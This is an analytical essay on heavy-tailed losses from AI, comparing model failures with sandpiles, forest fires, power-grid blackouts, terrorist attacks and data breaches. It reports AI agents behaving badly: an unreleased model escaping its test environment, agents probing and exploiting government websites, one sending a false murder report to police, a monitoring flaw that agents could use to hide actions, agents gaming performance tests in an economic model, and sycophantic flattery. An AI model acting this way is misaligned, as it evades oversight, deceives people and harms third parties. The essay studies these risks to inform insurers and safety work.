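CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but a user of GPT-4o could easily have mistaken flattery for a good answer. If a similar update made business agents slightly too willing to approve refunds or loans, losses could accumulate at thousands of companies before anyone noticed. Staged release would also give less protection, because the problem might not show up among the first users before everyone received the update. Nobody appears to have put a monetary value on the harm from the GPT-4o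 update, so the case shows how a common shock could happen but not how large the loss would be.

A provider can also cause a shock by withdrawing a model. Insurers that use the model to read claim documents, for example, might all have to delay payments at once.

### A model of a common loss

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, included a common shock in a model of an economy that uses AI agents. In his model, agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. This diversion occasionally causes incidents, some of which disrupt a service that many firms rely on. The agents need not coordinate or intend harm.

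Let X be the total amount of diverted capacity, r the average number of incidents per unit of X, and s the probability that an incident disrupts the shared service. If incidents occur independently, the probability of at least one common loss is

q = 1 - e^(-s·r·X).

For example, if diversion causes five incidents a year and each has a 1% chance of disrupting the service, q is about 4.9%. Halving that 1% chance by making the service harder to disrupt would reduce q as much as halving the number of incidents.

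The model can also produce feedback. A common loss reduces firms' income but not the agents' reward for the unauthorised task. A higher chance of loss therefore makes useful work less attractive to the agents, and they divert more capacity. For some parameter values, an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

To choose plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models for their assessments of 10,000 hypothetical software firms. He defined a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5% of total output. The models' central assessments imply very little feedback and a 0.1% to 1.3% annual probability of a common loss, but two of their 36 scenarios imply probabilities of 68% and 83%. These figures are based on the models' opinions rather than measurements, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

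His model also does not describe the distribution of loss sizes. Each common loss removes the same fixed fraction of output, however many incidents occur. This simplification is reasonable for one shared service, but the fraction has to come from outside the model.

### Backups, varied models and fast repairs

Trout and colleagues list several factors that make simultaneous failures less likely. They write that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready to take over. In the example, if backups worked for 80% of the largest provider's customers, its failure would cost $700 million instead of $3.5 billion.

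Backups are most useful when a model stops responding. A model that gives plausible but wrong answers does not trigger a switch, and the backup may make the same mistake. The backup may also run on the same cloud service as the original. Even in a simple outage, the other providers need enough spare capacity. If the provider with 35% of customers failed and all its customers moved to the two other large providers, which have 45% between them, demand on those two would rise by 78%. The shift could overload them, much as the failure of one power line can overload others. Trout and colleagues suggest preventing this with standard systems that reroute requests and spread demand.

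Each provider also offers several families of models, such as small, fast ones and slower ones that reason at length. These families tend to fail in different ways, so a defect in one might affect only some of the provider's customers. A failure in something the families share, such as the provider's login system or cloud supplier, could still affect all of them.

AI companies can also repair faults quickly. When a model runs on the provider's servers, one correction reaches every customer at once, whereas technicians had to visit each machine after the CrowdStrike outage. Trout and colleagues argue that frequent rebuilding also gives hidden defects less time to cause losses. But a correction cannot reverse payments that agents have already made, and frequent updates create more chances for new faults.

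Insurers currently limit their exposure by excluding large failures of model providers and capping payouts at tens of millions of dollars per policy. But a cap on each policy does not cap the total. If one failure led to full payouts on 1,000 policies with a $10 million limit each, insurers would owe $10 billion.

According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same model providers, clouds and tools. An insurer could start by asking its policyholders which models and clouds they use, including those behind their vendors' products and their backups. It could then calculate the largest loss each shared supplier could cause, even if that supplier had never failed.

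## Self-organized criticality: forest fires, power grids and the extension of AI autonomy

In the branching model, cascade sizes follow a power law over a wide range only if λ is very close to 1, the critical point. Newman points out that a real system is unlikely to sit there by coincidence. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to the critical point by themselves and stay there, which they called self-organized criticality. Electricity grids may behave this way, and AI companies might too if they keep giving agents more autonomy until something goes wrong and then pull back.

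### The sandpile and the forest

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld's model is a square grid with some grains of sand on each square. At each step, one grain lands on a random square. A square with four or more grains topples, losing four grains and adding one to each of its four neighbours. The neighbours may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear. The next grain lands only when all toppling has stopped. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings one grain causes.

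Suppose a 3×3 grid has three grains on every square. One more grain on the centre square causes 10 topplings and sends 12 grains over the edge. If another grain then lands on the centre square, no square topples, because the avalanche left the centre empty.

A nearly empty grid fills up because few grains reach the edge, and an overfull one collapses, so in the long run grains leave as fast as they arrive. Each grain moves to the edge in random steps, and the number of steps grows with the square of the grid's width, so doubling the width makes the average avalanche about four times as large. Only the size of the grid limits the largest avalanches.

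If any square can pass grains to any other, the tail exponent is 0.5, as in a branching process with λ = 1. The original sandpile, on a two-dimensional grid, does not follow a single power law exactly. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, needed separate exponents for small and large avalanches, which convert to tail exponents of 0.15 and 0.31 respectively.

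The forest-fire model of Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl also uses a grid. Trees appear on random empty squares at a steady rate. Occasionally lightning strikes a random square. If the square has a tree, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares, leaving those squares empty for new trees.

When trees are sparse, they form small clusters and fires stay small. If trees randomly fill 59% or more of a large grid, one cluster stretches across it, and a single lightning strike can burn most of the forest. Newman describes the forest as moving back and forth around this point as growth joins clusters and fires remove them. The best estimate he cites for the tail exponent is 0.19, so the average fire size depends heavily on the size of the forest.

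In the long run, fires must burn as many trees as grow. If one fire starts for every 1,000 new trees, the average fire burns 1,000 trees. If rangers prevented nine out of ten of these fires, the average would rise to 10,000. In this model, preventing small fires does not reduce the total damage unless something else removes the fuel.

### The preconditions

Both models need a load that builds up slowly across many connected parts, and a threshold below which each part holds its load or stays unaffected. An event must spread and finish before much new load arrives. It must also reduce the load, so the system becomes safer after large events and more dangerous during quiet periods.

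Muñoz (2018), in *Colloquium*, describes the last condition as a feedback between the system's activity and the load that controls it. This feedback brings the system exactly to the critical point only if loading is infinitely slower than release and the load passes between parts without loss. Otherwise the system fluctuates around the critical point, which is called self-organized quasi-criticality. Event sizes can still follow an approximate power law over a fairly wide range.

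### What real fires show

The sizes of wildfires on US federal land between 1986 and 1996 span six powers of ten. Newman gives them as an example of data that do not follow a power law, but adds that a power law with an exponential cutoff might fit. Marković and Gros also plot US federal fires from those years and see no power law across the whole range.

A cutoff in fire sizes is consistent with the forest-fire model, because simulated fires cannot outgrow the grid. The exponent is harder to reconcile with the model. In 1998 Bruce Malamud, Gleb Morein and Donald Turcotte reported power laws in four sets of fire records from the United States and Australia, and argued that forests are an example of self-organized criticality. Their fits convert to tail exponents of about 0.3 to 0.5, which means that raising the size threshold a hundredfold makes fires above it 4 to 10 times rarer, compared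 with only 2.4 times rarer in the model.

Power-law fire sizes can also arise without a critical point, for example if fires grow exponentially until rain or firefighters stop them at random times. Newman writes that nobody seriously proposes the forest-fire model as an accurate picture of real forests, which are far more complex.

### Highly optimized tolerance

Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed a rival explanation, highly optimized tolerance, in which heavy tails result from good design. They imagined a forester who plants trees in blocks separated by firebreaks. Firebreaks take up land that could grow timber, so the forester makes the blocks small where fires often start and large where they rarely do.

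A calculation shows how this can produce a power law. Suppose sparks land at a rate p per hectare, and each burns a square block with sides of length L. The expected loss per hectare is proportional to p·L², while firebreaks take up a share of the land proportional to 1/L. The combined loss from fires and firebreaks is lowest when L is proportional to p^(-1/3), which makes the area of a block proportional to p^(-2/3). Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best blocks have 100 times the area.

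Now suppose sparks become exponentially rarer with distance from a road. Fires larger than A start only beyond the distance where p has fallen to a level proportional to A^(-3/2), and the number of sparks beyond that point is proportional to p at that distance. Fire sizes therefore follow a power law with α = 1.5, even though spark distances have a thin-tailed distribution. If p were instead inversely proportional to the square of the distance, α would be 0.75. In both cases the power law ends at the largest block size the forest allows.

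In the Drossel–Schwabl forest, a relative of the sandpile, large fires can start wherever trees have grown together. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, they start where the forester expected few sparks and so placed few firebreaks. Their forest is also fragile when those expectations are wrong. For example, a new road through the remote blocks would bring frequent sparks to the places with the fewest firebreaks.

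AI companies similarly concentrate their tests on the failures they expect. OpenAI, for example, had not specifically measured flattery before it released the GPT-4o update. Highly optimized tolerance could explain this gap, but so could an ordinary oversight. Carlson and Doyle's power law requires protection that closely follows the probability of each failure, and AI companies do not know those probabilities well enough to design such protection.

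### Spare capacity in power grids

Carreras and colleagues, whose blackout data show tail exponents close to 1, suggested in 2004 that power grids organize themselves towards a critical point. Growing demand uses up spare capacity. A line running at 70% of its limit will reach it in 18 years if demand grows by 2% a year. As margins shrink, each failure is more likely to overload other lines. Eventually a large blackout occurs, and utilities strengthen the lines that failed and run the grid more cautiously. Spare capacity is expensive, so they have little reason to add more than recent blackouts seem to justify. Demand then starts to use up the spare capacity again.

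The loading takes years and a blackout usually lasts hours or days, so the timescales are well separated. Carreras and colleagues also found that North American blackouts were moderately correlated over long periods, as were avalanches in a simulated sandpile.

This evidence is indirect. Newman left blackouts out of his review because he thought the claims that their sizes follow a power law were not well enough supported. Later records fit a power law better, but a good fit does not prove that upgrades caused it. Estimates of λ from line outages also stay below the critical value.

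Utilities also act before blackouts happen. They normally plan a grid so that it can lose any single major component without overloading the rest. Highly optimized tolerance may describe such a grid better than self-organized criticality does, because the grid withstands the expected single failures but remains exposed to rare combinations of them.

### Pauses and restarts at AI companies

AI development has a rough counterpart to each of the preconditions.

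| Precondition | Forest-fire model | Power grid | AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loading | Trees grow | Demand uses up spare capacity | Companies give agents more access and longer tasks |
| Threshold | Clusters of trees join up | The load on a line exceeds its limit | Agents become able to get around a safeguard |
| Fast release | A fire burns a whole cluster | Overloads spread from line to line | Unsafe behaviour spreads among agents |
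| Feedback | Burnt land blocks later fires | Utilities strengthen the grid | Companies pause training or withdraw access |

The feedback is the easiest part to document. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

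Anthropic also paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). They add that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) specifies that the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

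OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause instead to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked.

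Anthropic restricted its agents further in October. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* describes a review in which the company found that its agents had exploited websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that one had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic said the agents would stay offline during internal tests until it was confident it could control and track them.

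OpenAI's two pauses, with a restart and another incident in between, look like the cycle proposed for power grids. The October restart fits less well, because the agents returned with less access than before. The second cycle would be complete only if OpenAI later relaxed the new limits.

Anthropic's most recent delay is evidence that incidents are not the only source of feedback. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident or reasonable concern about one had caused the delay. The summer's incidents may still have influenced him, but a company that slows down before anything goes wrong could stay well short of a critical point.

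Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, although Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competition and from investors who want new models quickly.

### Where the parallel is weak

The separation of timescales between loading and release is much smaller for AI than for a power grid. The length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and the agents behind the Hugging Face attack used their message board for about five days. Comparing these two periods gives a crude estimate that loading was only about 24 times slower than release. For a grid that takes 18 years to use up its margin and one day to black out and recover, the ratio is over 6,000. AI development could therefore be quasi-critical at best.

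A sandpile avalanche also removes sand whether or not anyone notices it, whereas an AI incident reduces autonomy only if the company detects it and decides to act. If incidents go unnoticed, autonomy keeps growing. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

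Most of these decisions also concerned training and internal tests, so they are weak evidence about the many businesses that run agents on models they have bought. A pause at one AI company does not reduce AI autonomy at another.

### Why a feedback does not show criticality

A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. It has a threshold and feedback, but the temperature swings are all about the same size. Feedback can keep a system at any level, but only some levels are critical.

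Suppose a company extends its AI's autonomy over time, raising λ by 0.01 a month. After every incident above a certain size, it reduces autonomy, lowering λ by 0.1. In the long run, these reductions must happen once every ten months on average, or λ would keep rising or falling. The table gives rough results for three such companies, using the branching model of cascades.

| Initial errors per month | Incidents that prompt a pullback | Usual range of λ | Cutoff at the top of the range |
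|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 100 failures | 0.66–0.76 | About 30 failures |
| 6 | Over 100 failures | 0.82–0.92 | About 300 failures |
| 6 | Over 10,000 failures | 0.93–1.03 | Size of the whole system |

All three companies extend autonomy until an incident occurs and then pull back, and they pull back equally often and by the same amount. Only the third comes near the critical point, because it responds only to very large incidents. If the second company began responding to incidents of 20 failures, λ would settle even lower. The records of pauses in 2026 show that companies respond to incidents, but not where λ has settled.

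To find out, researchers would have to measure how agent systems respond to disturbances. Muñoz describes spreading experiments, in which researchers disturb one part of a quiet system and record how far the effects travel. A company could plant harmless errors in an isolated copy of its agent system and count how many outputs each one affects.

Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents would test for finite-size scaling, in which the cutoff at a critical point grows with the number of agents. At λ = 0.9, the cutoff would stay at about 190 failures once there were many more agents than that. Measuring recovery times would be another check, since in the simple model Muñoz describes, a small disturbance takes ten times as long to fade at λ = 0.99 as at 0.9.

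To show that the system had organized itself, researchers would need a series of measurements in which λ returned to about 1 both after companies extended autonomy and after they reduced it. A single measurement near 1 would not be enough. Nobody appears to have published such a series for AI agents.

### Perrier's threshold argument

Crossing a threshold might produce very large losses without any cascade. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers an AI system that is safe until a control parameter passes a critical value, and then jumps to a harmful state. He suggests that the parameter might measure the system's computing resources, its autonomy, or the intensity of attacks on it. He argues that if the parameter varies randomly around the threshold, losses can have a tail that approximately follows a power law.

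Let z be the distance past the threshold. (Perrier uses α for the control parameter, but here α remains the tail exponent.) In his model, the size of the harmful state is proportional to either z^m or z^(-m), and the loss is that size raised to the power p. The loss is therefore proportional to either z^(mp) or z^(-mp), and the two cases have very different tails.

If the exponent is negative, damage diverges at the threshold, so the smallest crossings do the most harm. A loss above y requires z to be less than a distance proportional to y^(-1/(mp)). As long as the parameter has a roughly constant, non-zero density just past the threshold, the probability of landing within that distance is proportional to the distance itself:

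P(loss > y) ∝ y^(-1/(mp)).

This is a power law with α = 1/(mp), regardless of the rest of the parameter's distribution. Newman describes the same mechanism for any quantity that is a negative power of another. A feedback that kept autonomy close to the threshold would make crossings more frequent but would not change α.

If the exponent is positive, damage grows with the distance, and a loss above y requires z to exceed a distance proportional to y^(1/(mp)). The tail of the losses then depends on how often the parameter goes far past the threshold. If the parameter has an upper limit, so does the loss. If the parameter has an exponential tail, losses have an exponential tail when mp is 1 and a stretched exponential tail when mp is above 1. If the parameter follows a power law with tail exponent a, losses follow a power law with α = a/(mp).

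The table compares the two cases for mp = 2. In every row, the average distance past the threshold is 1, and a crossing of exactly that distance costs $1 million.

| Distribution of the distance | Growing damage, over $100 million | Growing damage, over $10 billion | Diverging damage, over $100 million | Diverging damage, over $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | Impossible | Impossible | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
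| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | Negligible | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100 |
| Power law, tail exponent 3 | 1 in 216 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 67 |

All three distributions give a power law with α = 0.5 when damage diverges. When damage grows with the distance, only the last row gives one, with α = 1.5, because its parameter already followed a power law.

Perrier combines assumptions from both cases, and they contradict each other. His proof assumes that damage diverges at the threshold, so the distance from the threshold that corresponds to a loss of y shrinks to zero as y grows. His main example is a fold, a standard form from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps between stable states. There he uses m = 1/2 with a positive exponent, so the same distance grows with y. His formula for the fold also has no stable state below the threshold, although he assumes a safe one there.

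He concludes that limiting the probability of very large losses is effectively the same as limiting the probability of a crossing, but this does not follow in either case. With diverging damage, the largest losses come from crossings within a small distance of the threshold, whereas his equation counts crossings beyond that distance. With growing damage, the largest losses come only from crossings that go very far past the threshold. Preventing crossings prevents these losses, but the probability of a crossing is only an upper bound on the probability of a very large loss.

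Perrier also matches 1/(mp) to the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, which statisticians often fit to extreme losses. But the shape parameter is the reciprocal of the tail exponent, so it should equal mp instead when damage diverges. He acknowledges that the control parameter's own tail could be exponential or polynomial, and that his result needs a suitable tail.

Slow detection could make damage worst just past a threshold. Suppose an AI agent that approves loans starts to make slightly more errors than its operator would accept. The number of cases needed to detect an excess error rate of z is roughly proportional to 1/z², while the average harm per case is proportional to z. Total harm before detection is then proportional to 1/z, which gives α = 1. The power law ends where the excess is so small that the agent handles too few cases for anyone to detect it.

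In most other situations, going further past a safe limit presumably does more harm, and the tail of the losses depends on the control parameter. A company can cap the autonomy of its own agents, which limits how far that parameter can go. It has much less control over the intensity of attacks, because attackers choose their targets and how much effort to put in.

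## Strategic adversaries: terrorist attacks, cybercrime and AI misuse

A terrorist or a thief can look for the place where an attack would do the most damage for the least effort, whereas storms and lightning strike regardless of how well a target is protected. Suppose ten companies hold equally valuable data, and nine stop 99% of attempted intrusions while the tenth stops 80%. If attackers chose at random, 2.9% of attempts would succeed. If they all knew which company was weakest and attacked it, 20% would succeed, about seven times as many.

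Attackers also respond to defences. Carlson and Doyle's forester can rely on sparks to keep landing near the road, but an arsonist would target the large remote blocks with few firebreaks. Past losses are a weaker guide when there is an attacker, because both sides change their behaviour in response to them.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. The 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person caused an average of 4.35 deaths each. The deadliest killed 2,749 people in New York on September 11, 2001. The database counts each location separately, so that day's attacks appear as three events.

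The power law starts at 12 deaths, and the 547 attacks above that threshold give a tail exponent of 1.38 ± 0.06. Attacks with at least 120 deaths should therefore be about 24 times rarer than attacks with at least 12. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law (p ≥ 0.94), but Clauset and colleagues rejected a lognormal.

Clauset and Woodard's later analysis, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), used 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007 and was less conclusive about the lognormal. The power law again passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.40), but a likelihood ratio test could not distinguish it from a lognormal or a stretched exponential in the tail. They therefore used all three distributions to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York. For the historical estimate, they left that attack out of the data.

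| Distribution of the tail | 1968–2007 | Ten years, 400 deadly attacks a year | Ten years, 2,000 a year | Ten years, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

None of the three distributions makes an attack as deadly as the one in New York very improbable. Its estimated historical probability varies by a factor of nearly three depending on the distribution, and the estimates would vary more for an attack ten times as deadly.

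These estimates treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Attackers do copy one another. The failed attack on the London Underground on July 21, 2005, seems to have imitated the bombings two weeks earlier.

Other data sets show a similar pattern. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports that deaths per attack between 2002 and 2014 followed power laws, and gives two cities as examples. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) groups related events in armed conflicts into chains. A lognormal fits the full range of chain sizes slightly better than a power law, but the power law fits the tail better.

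The size of the city attacked doesn't seem to explain why deaths from terrorist attacks follow a power law. City populations also roughly follow a power law, but Clauset and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a city's population and the number of deaths in an attack there.

### Plots that grow until someone stops them

Clauset and colleagues proposed instead that the potential severity of a plot grows exponentially with planning time. Each extra month also gives the police another chance to discover the plot and the plotters another chance to abandon it. If plots fail at a constant rate μ and their potential severity grows at rate g, the attacks that go ahead have a tail exponent of μ/g, as in the model of outbreaks that end at random times. An exponent of 1.38 would mean that 62% of plots fail in the time their potential severity takes to double.

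The paper's formula inverts this ratio, so it implies that faster growth in severity makes the tail thinner. The paper's verbal argument works with the corrected ratio. If states have a slight advantage over terrorists, μ is slightly larger than g and the exponent is a little above 1.

This model allows the exponent to vary between places and weapons, as it does in practice. For deaths and injuries combined, the tail exponent is 1.02 ± 0.09 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD and 1.51 ± 0.07 elsewhere, so the OECD has the heavier tail. This is hard to reconcile with the model, because wealthy countries presumably detect more plots, which should make their tail thinner unless plots there also grow in severity much faster.

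### Groups that merge and break up

In *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism*, Johnson, Spagat and colleagues model the attacking force as a set of groups that sometimes merge and sometimes break up. Every group is equally likely to attack, and the number of casualties is proportional to the group's strength. In the long run, the model gives a tail exponent of 1.5, close to the exponents they found for the wars in Iraq, Colombia and Afghanistan.

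Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, worked out which assumptions matter. In their version, two groups with k and l members merge at a rate proportional to k·l, the number of possible personal ties between them, and a group that breaks up splits into individuals. The number of people in groups of size k then falls as k^(-3/2), the same power as in a branching process with λ = 1. Dividing by k shows that the number of such groups falls as k^(-5/2), so the tail exponent is 1.5.

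The result holds for any relationship between a group's size and its chance of breaking up, provided the total number of people is large. The merging rule matters much more. If groups of sizes k and l merge at a rate proportional to (k·l)^a, the tail exponent is a + 1/2.

Catching plots sooner therefore thins the tail in the planning model, but breaking up groups more often leaves the exponent at 1.5 in the merging model. Only a change in how groups join together would alter that exponent. An intensive police campaign could in principle show which model is more accurate. Clauset and Wiegel call their assumptions strong and possibly unrealistic, and note that systematic data on the internal structure of terrorist groups are very scarce.

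A universal exponent of 1.5 also looks doubtful. *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism*, an earlier paper on the same model, assumes larger groups can be sturdier to explain exponents of about 0.8 for conventional wars and 0.7 for terrorism in the G7 countries. With this extra parameter, the model can match many conflicts, but it no longer predicts 1.5. The value of 1.5 also depends on the assumption that all groups attack equally often. If a group's attack rate were proportional to its size, the exponent would fall to 0.5.

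### Why strategy alone does not produce a power law

The power law comes from exponential growth in one model and from merging in the other. Neither model includes a choice of target. Adding a clever attacker to a system without a process like exponential growth or merging would not necessarily give it a heavy tail.

Suppose a defender protects each target so that an attacker's chance of success is inversely proportional to the target's value. Every target then offers the same expected gain, so attackers have no reason to prefer any of them. If they spread their attacks evenly and the values follow a power law with tail exponent a, losses follow a power law with exponent a + 1, so strategy makes the heavy tail thinner. If all the targets are worth about the same, the losses are also about the same, so strategy in this example cannot create a heavy tail.

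Many criminals also have reason to avoid spectacular crimes. Suppose a fraudster's risk of arrest is 1% per job, plus an amount that grows with the square of the sum stolen and reaches another 1% at $10,000. Before being arrested, the fraudster could expect to steal a total of about $99,000 by taking $1,000 at a time, $500,000 by taking $10,000 at a time, or $300,000 by taking $30,000 at a time. Fraudsters who face these odds would all steal about $10,000 at a time, and their thefts would have a thin tail. Terrorists who want publicity have an incentive to make their attacks spectacular.

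Defenders can also cap losses directly, for example with limits on transfers. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack that exploited a flaw in the cryptocurrency exchange Balancer. The theft succeeded in some pools of funds, where the team's power to order an emergency pause had expired. In newer pools, the team could still order a pause, which contained the loss.

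### Records lost in data breaches

Researchers disagree about the shape of the tail of cyber losses. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 records, it found a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean unless the tail has a cutoff.

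They trace the exponent to the sizes of the organisations that hold the data. The number of organisations above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, and the largest breaches grow as organisation size to the power 1.3. Only an organisation larger than some multiple of V^(1/1.3) can therefore lose V records, and the share of organisations that large falls as V^(-0.77). The exponent of 0.77 matches the measured one within its error. The calculation's only assumption about attackers is that, once inside, they can steal many records about as easily as a few.

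Maillart and Sornette compared the power law only with a stretched exponential. In 2015 the computer scientists Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest analysed ten years of US breaches and concluded that breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution. They also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over that decade.

The two findings conflict less than they seem, because Edwards and colleagues described breaches of all sizes, whereas the power law applies only to the largest. Maillart and Sornette argue that their curve bends below 70,000 records because the catalogue misses many small thefts. These omissions could make a power law look lognormal overall. But a lognormal can also look like a power law over a limited range, so the disagreement about the largest breaches remains.

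Neither result gives the tail of monetary losses. If the cost of a breach grew only with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for money, and the mean loss would be finite.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) set out to test power laws for cyber insurance against a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff. It describes the lognormal as the fastest of the three to decay. That can be true within the range of a data set, but a power law with the usual exponential cutoff eventually falls faster than any lognormal. The lognormal therefore does not necessarily give the lowest probability of losses far larger than any in an insurer's records.

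### A reported power law in cryptocurrency thefts

Elem and Talmon also examined the sizes of cryptocurrency losses from 601 technical exploits between 2016 and 2026 that emergency measures could in theory have stopped. The losses totaled $9.6 billion. They report an exponent of about 1.33, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001, and present these figures as validation of a power law.

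In the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a small p-value is evidence against the fitted distribution, so a value below 0.001 rejects the power law. The reported numbers are consistent with this test. A statistic of 0.150 gives a p-value of about 4 in a trillion for 601 losses, and would give one below 0.001 for any sample larger than about 170. If Elem and Talmon estimated the exponent from the same losses, the correct p-value would be even lower.

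A small p-value could support a power law if it came from a comparison with another distribution, such as an exponential, but the paper doesn't name one. It also doesn't give the fitting method or the loss at which the power law starts. If the fit included every small theft, the largest thefts might still follow a power law.

It is also unclear whether 1.33 is the tail exponent or the density exponent, in which case the tail exponent would be 0.33. The paper's other figures fit neither reading well. With a tail exponent of 1.33, the largest 50 of 601 losses should make up about 54% of the total, but Elem and Talmon report that fewer than 50 made up about 80%. With a tail exponent of 0.33, the largest theft would typically account for about two thirds of the total, or $6.4 billion, but the Ronin bridge theft, one of the largest they discuss, came to $625 million. The losses are very concentrated,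 but Elem and Talmon do not show that they follow a power law.

### More attacks, more damage and a higher cutoff

AI could make misuse worse by increasing the number of attacks, the damage each one does or the largest possible damage. The table's baseline is 1,000 attacks a year, each costing at least $1 million, with α = 1.4 and each loss capped at $1 billion.

| Change | Attacks over $100 million | Attacks over $10 billion | Average total per year |
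|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 a year | None | $3.3 billion |
| Twice as many attacks | 3.2 a year | None | $6.7 billion |
| Twice the damage per attack | 4.2 a year | None | $6.6 billion |
| Cutoff rises to $100 billion | 1.6 a year | 1 in 400 years | $3.5 billion |
| α falls to 0.7 | 40 a year | None | $24 billion |
| α falls to 0.7 and cutoff rises to $100 billion | 40 a year | 1.6 a year | $103 billion |

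Doubling the number of attacks makes losses of every size twice as frequent without changing the shape of the tail. Doubling the damage of every attack also leaves α unchanged, but it makes losses above any large threshold about 2.6 times as frequent, as long as the threshold is well below the cutoff. An analyst who counted only large losses could not distinguish this from a 2.6-fold rise in the number of attacks.

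A higher cutoff changes only the far end of the tail. It adds little to the average when α is 1.4 but more than quadruples it when α is 0.7.

The exponent changes if AI helps ambitious attacks more than modest ones. In the planning model, the exponent would fall from 1.4 to 0.7 if AI doubled the speed at which plots grow in severity but did not help the police.

Past changes in frequency mostly left the tail of the size distribution unchanged. Clauset and Woodard report that deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share with at least ten deaths stayed at about 8%. Data breaches also became much more frequent until July 2006, with no significant change in the distribution of their sizes. Frequency and severity may have different causes. When Clauset and colleagues used a regression model that explains how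 many attacks countries suffer to predict deaths per attack, its highest prediction was below 10.

More attackers can still make the tail heavier if the newcomers use different methods. International attacks make up 12% of Clauset and Woodard's data, but their tail exponent is 0.93, compared with 1.4 for all attacks. The 19 chemical and biological attacks in the earlier study had an exponent of about 0.5, although that estimate is very uncertain and the database overstates the casualties of the largest. Such attacks have been too rare to contribute much to overall risk. If AI made them more common, they could dominate the tail while remaining a tiny share of all attacks.

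### Evidence on AI-assisted misuse

The evidence on fraud and hacking mostly concerns the number of attacks. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote the emails on its own got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The system makes expert-quality phishing emails cheap enough to send to far more people.

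In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. That November, it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Both cases suggest that AI lets a small team attack more targets. However, they cannot show a change in α, and Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models.

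AI may also be raising the cutoff. Trout and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser without human help. An attacker who exploits a flaw in such widely used software could reach a large share of the world's computers at once, and instructions that copy themselves between AI agents could spread an attack further. The Mythos example is evidence of a model's capabilities, but not of an actual loss.

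The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 participants who could use AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). There were so few successes that the results are consistent with AI having either doubled or halved the success rate.

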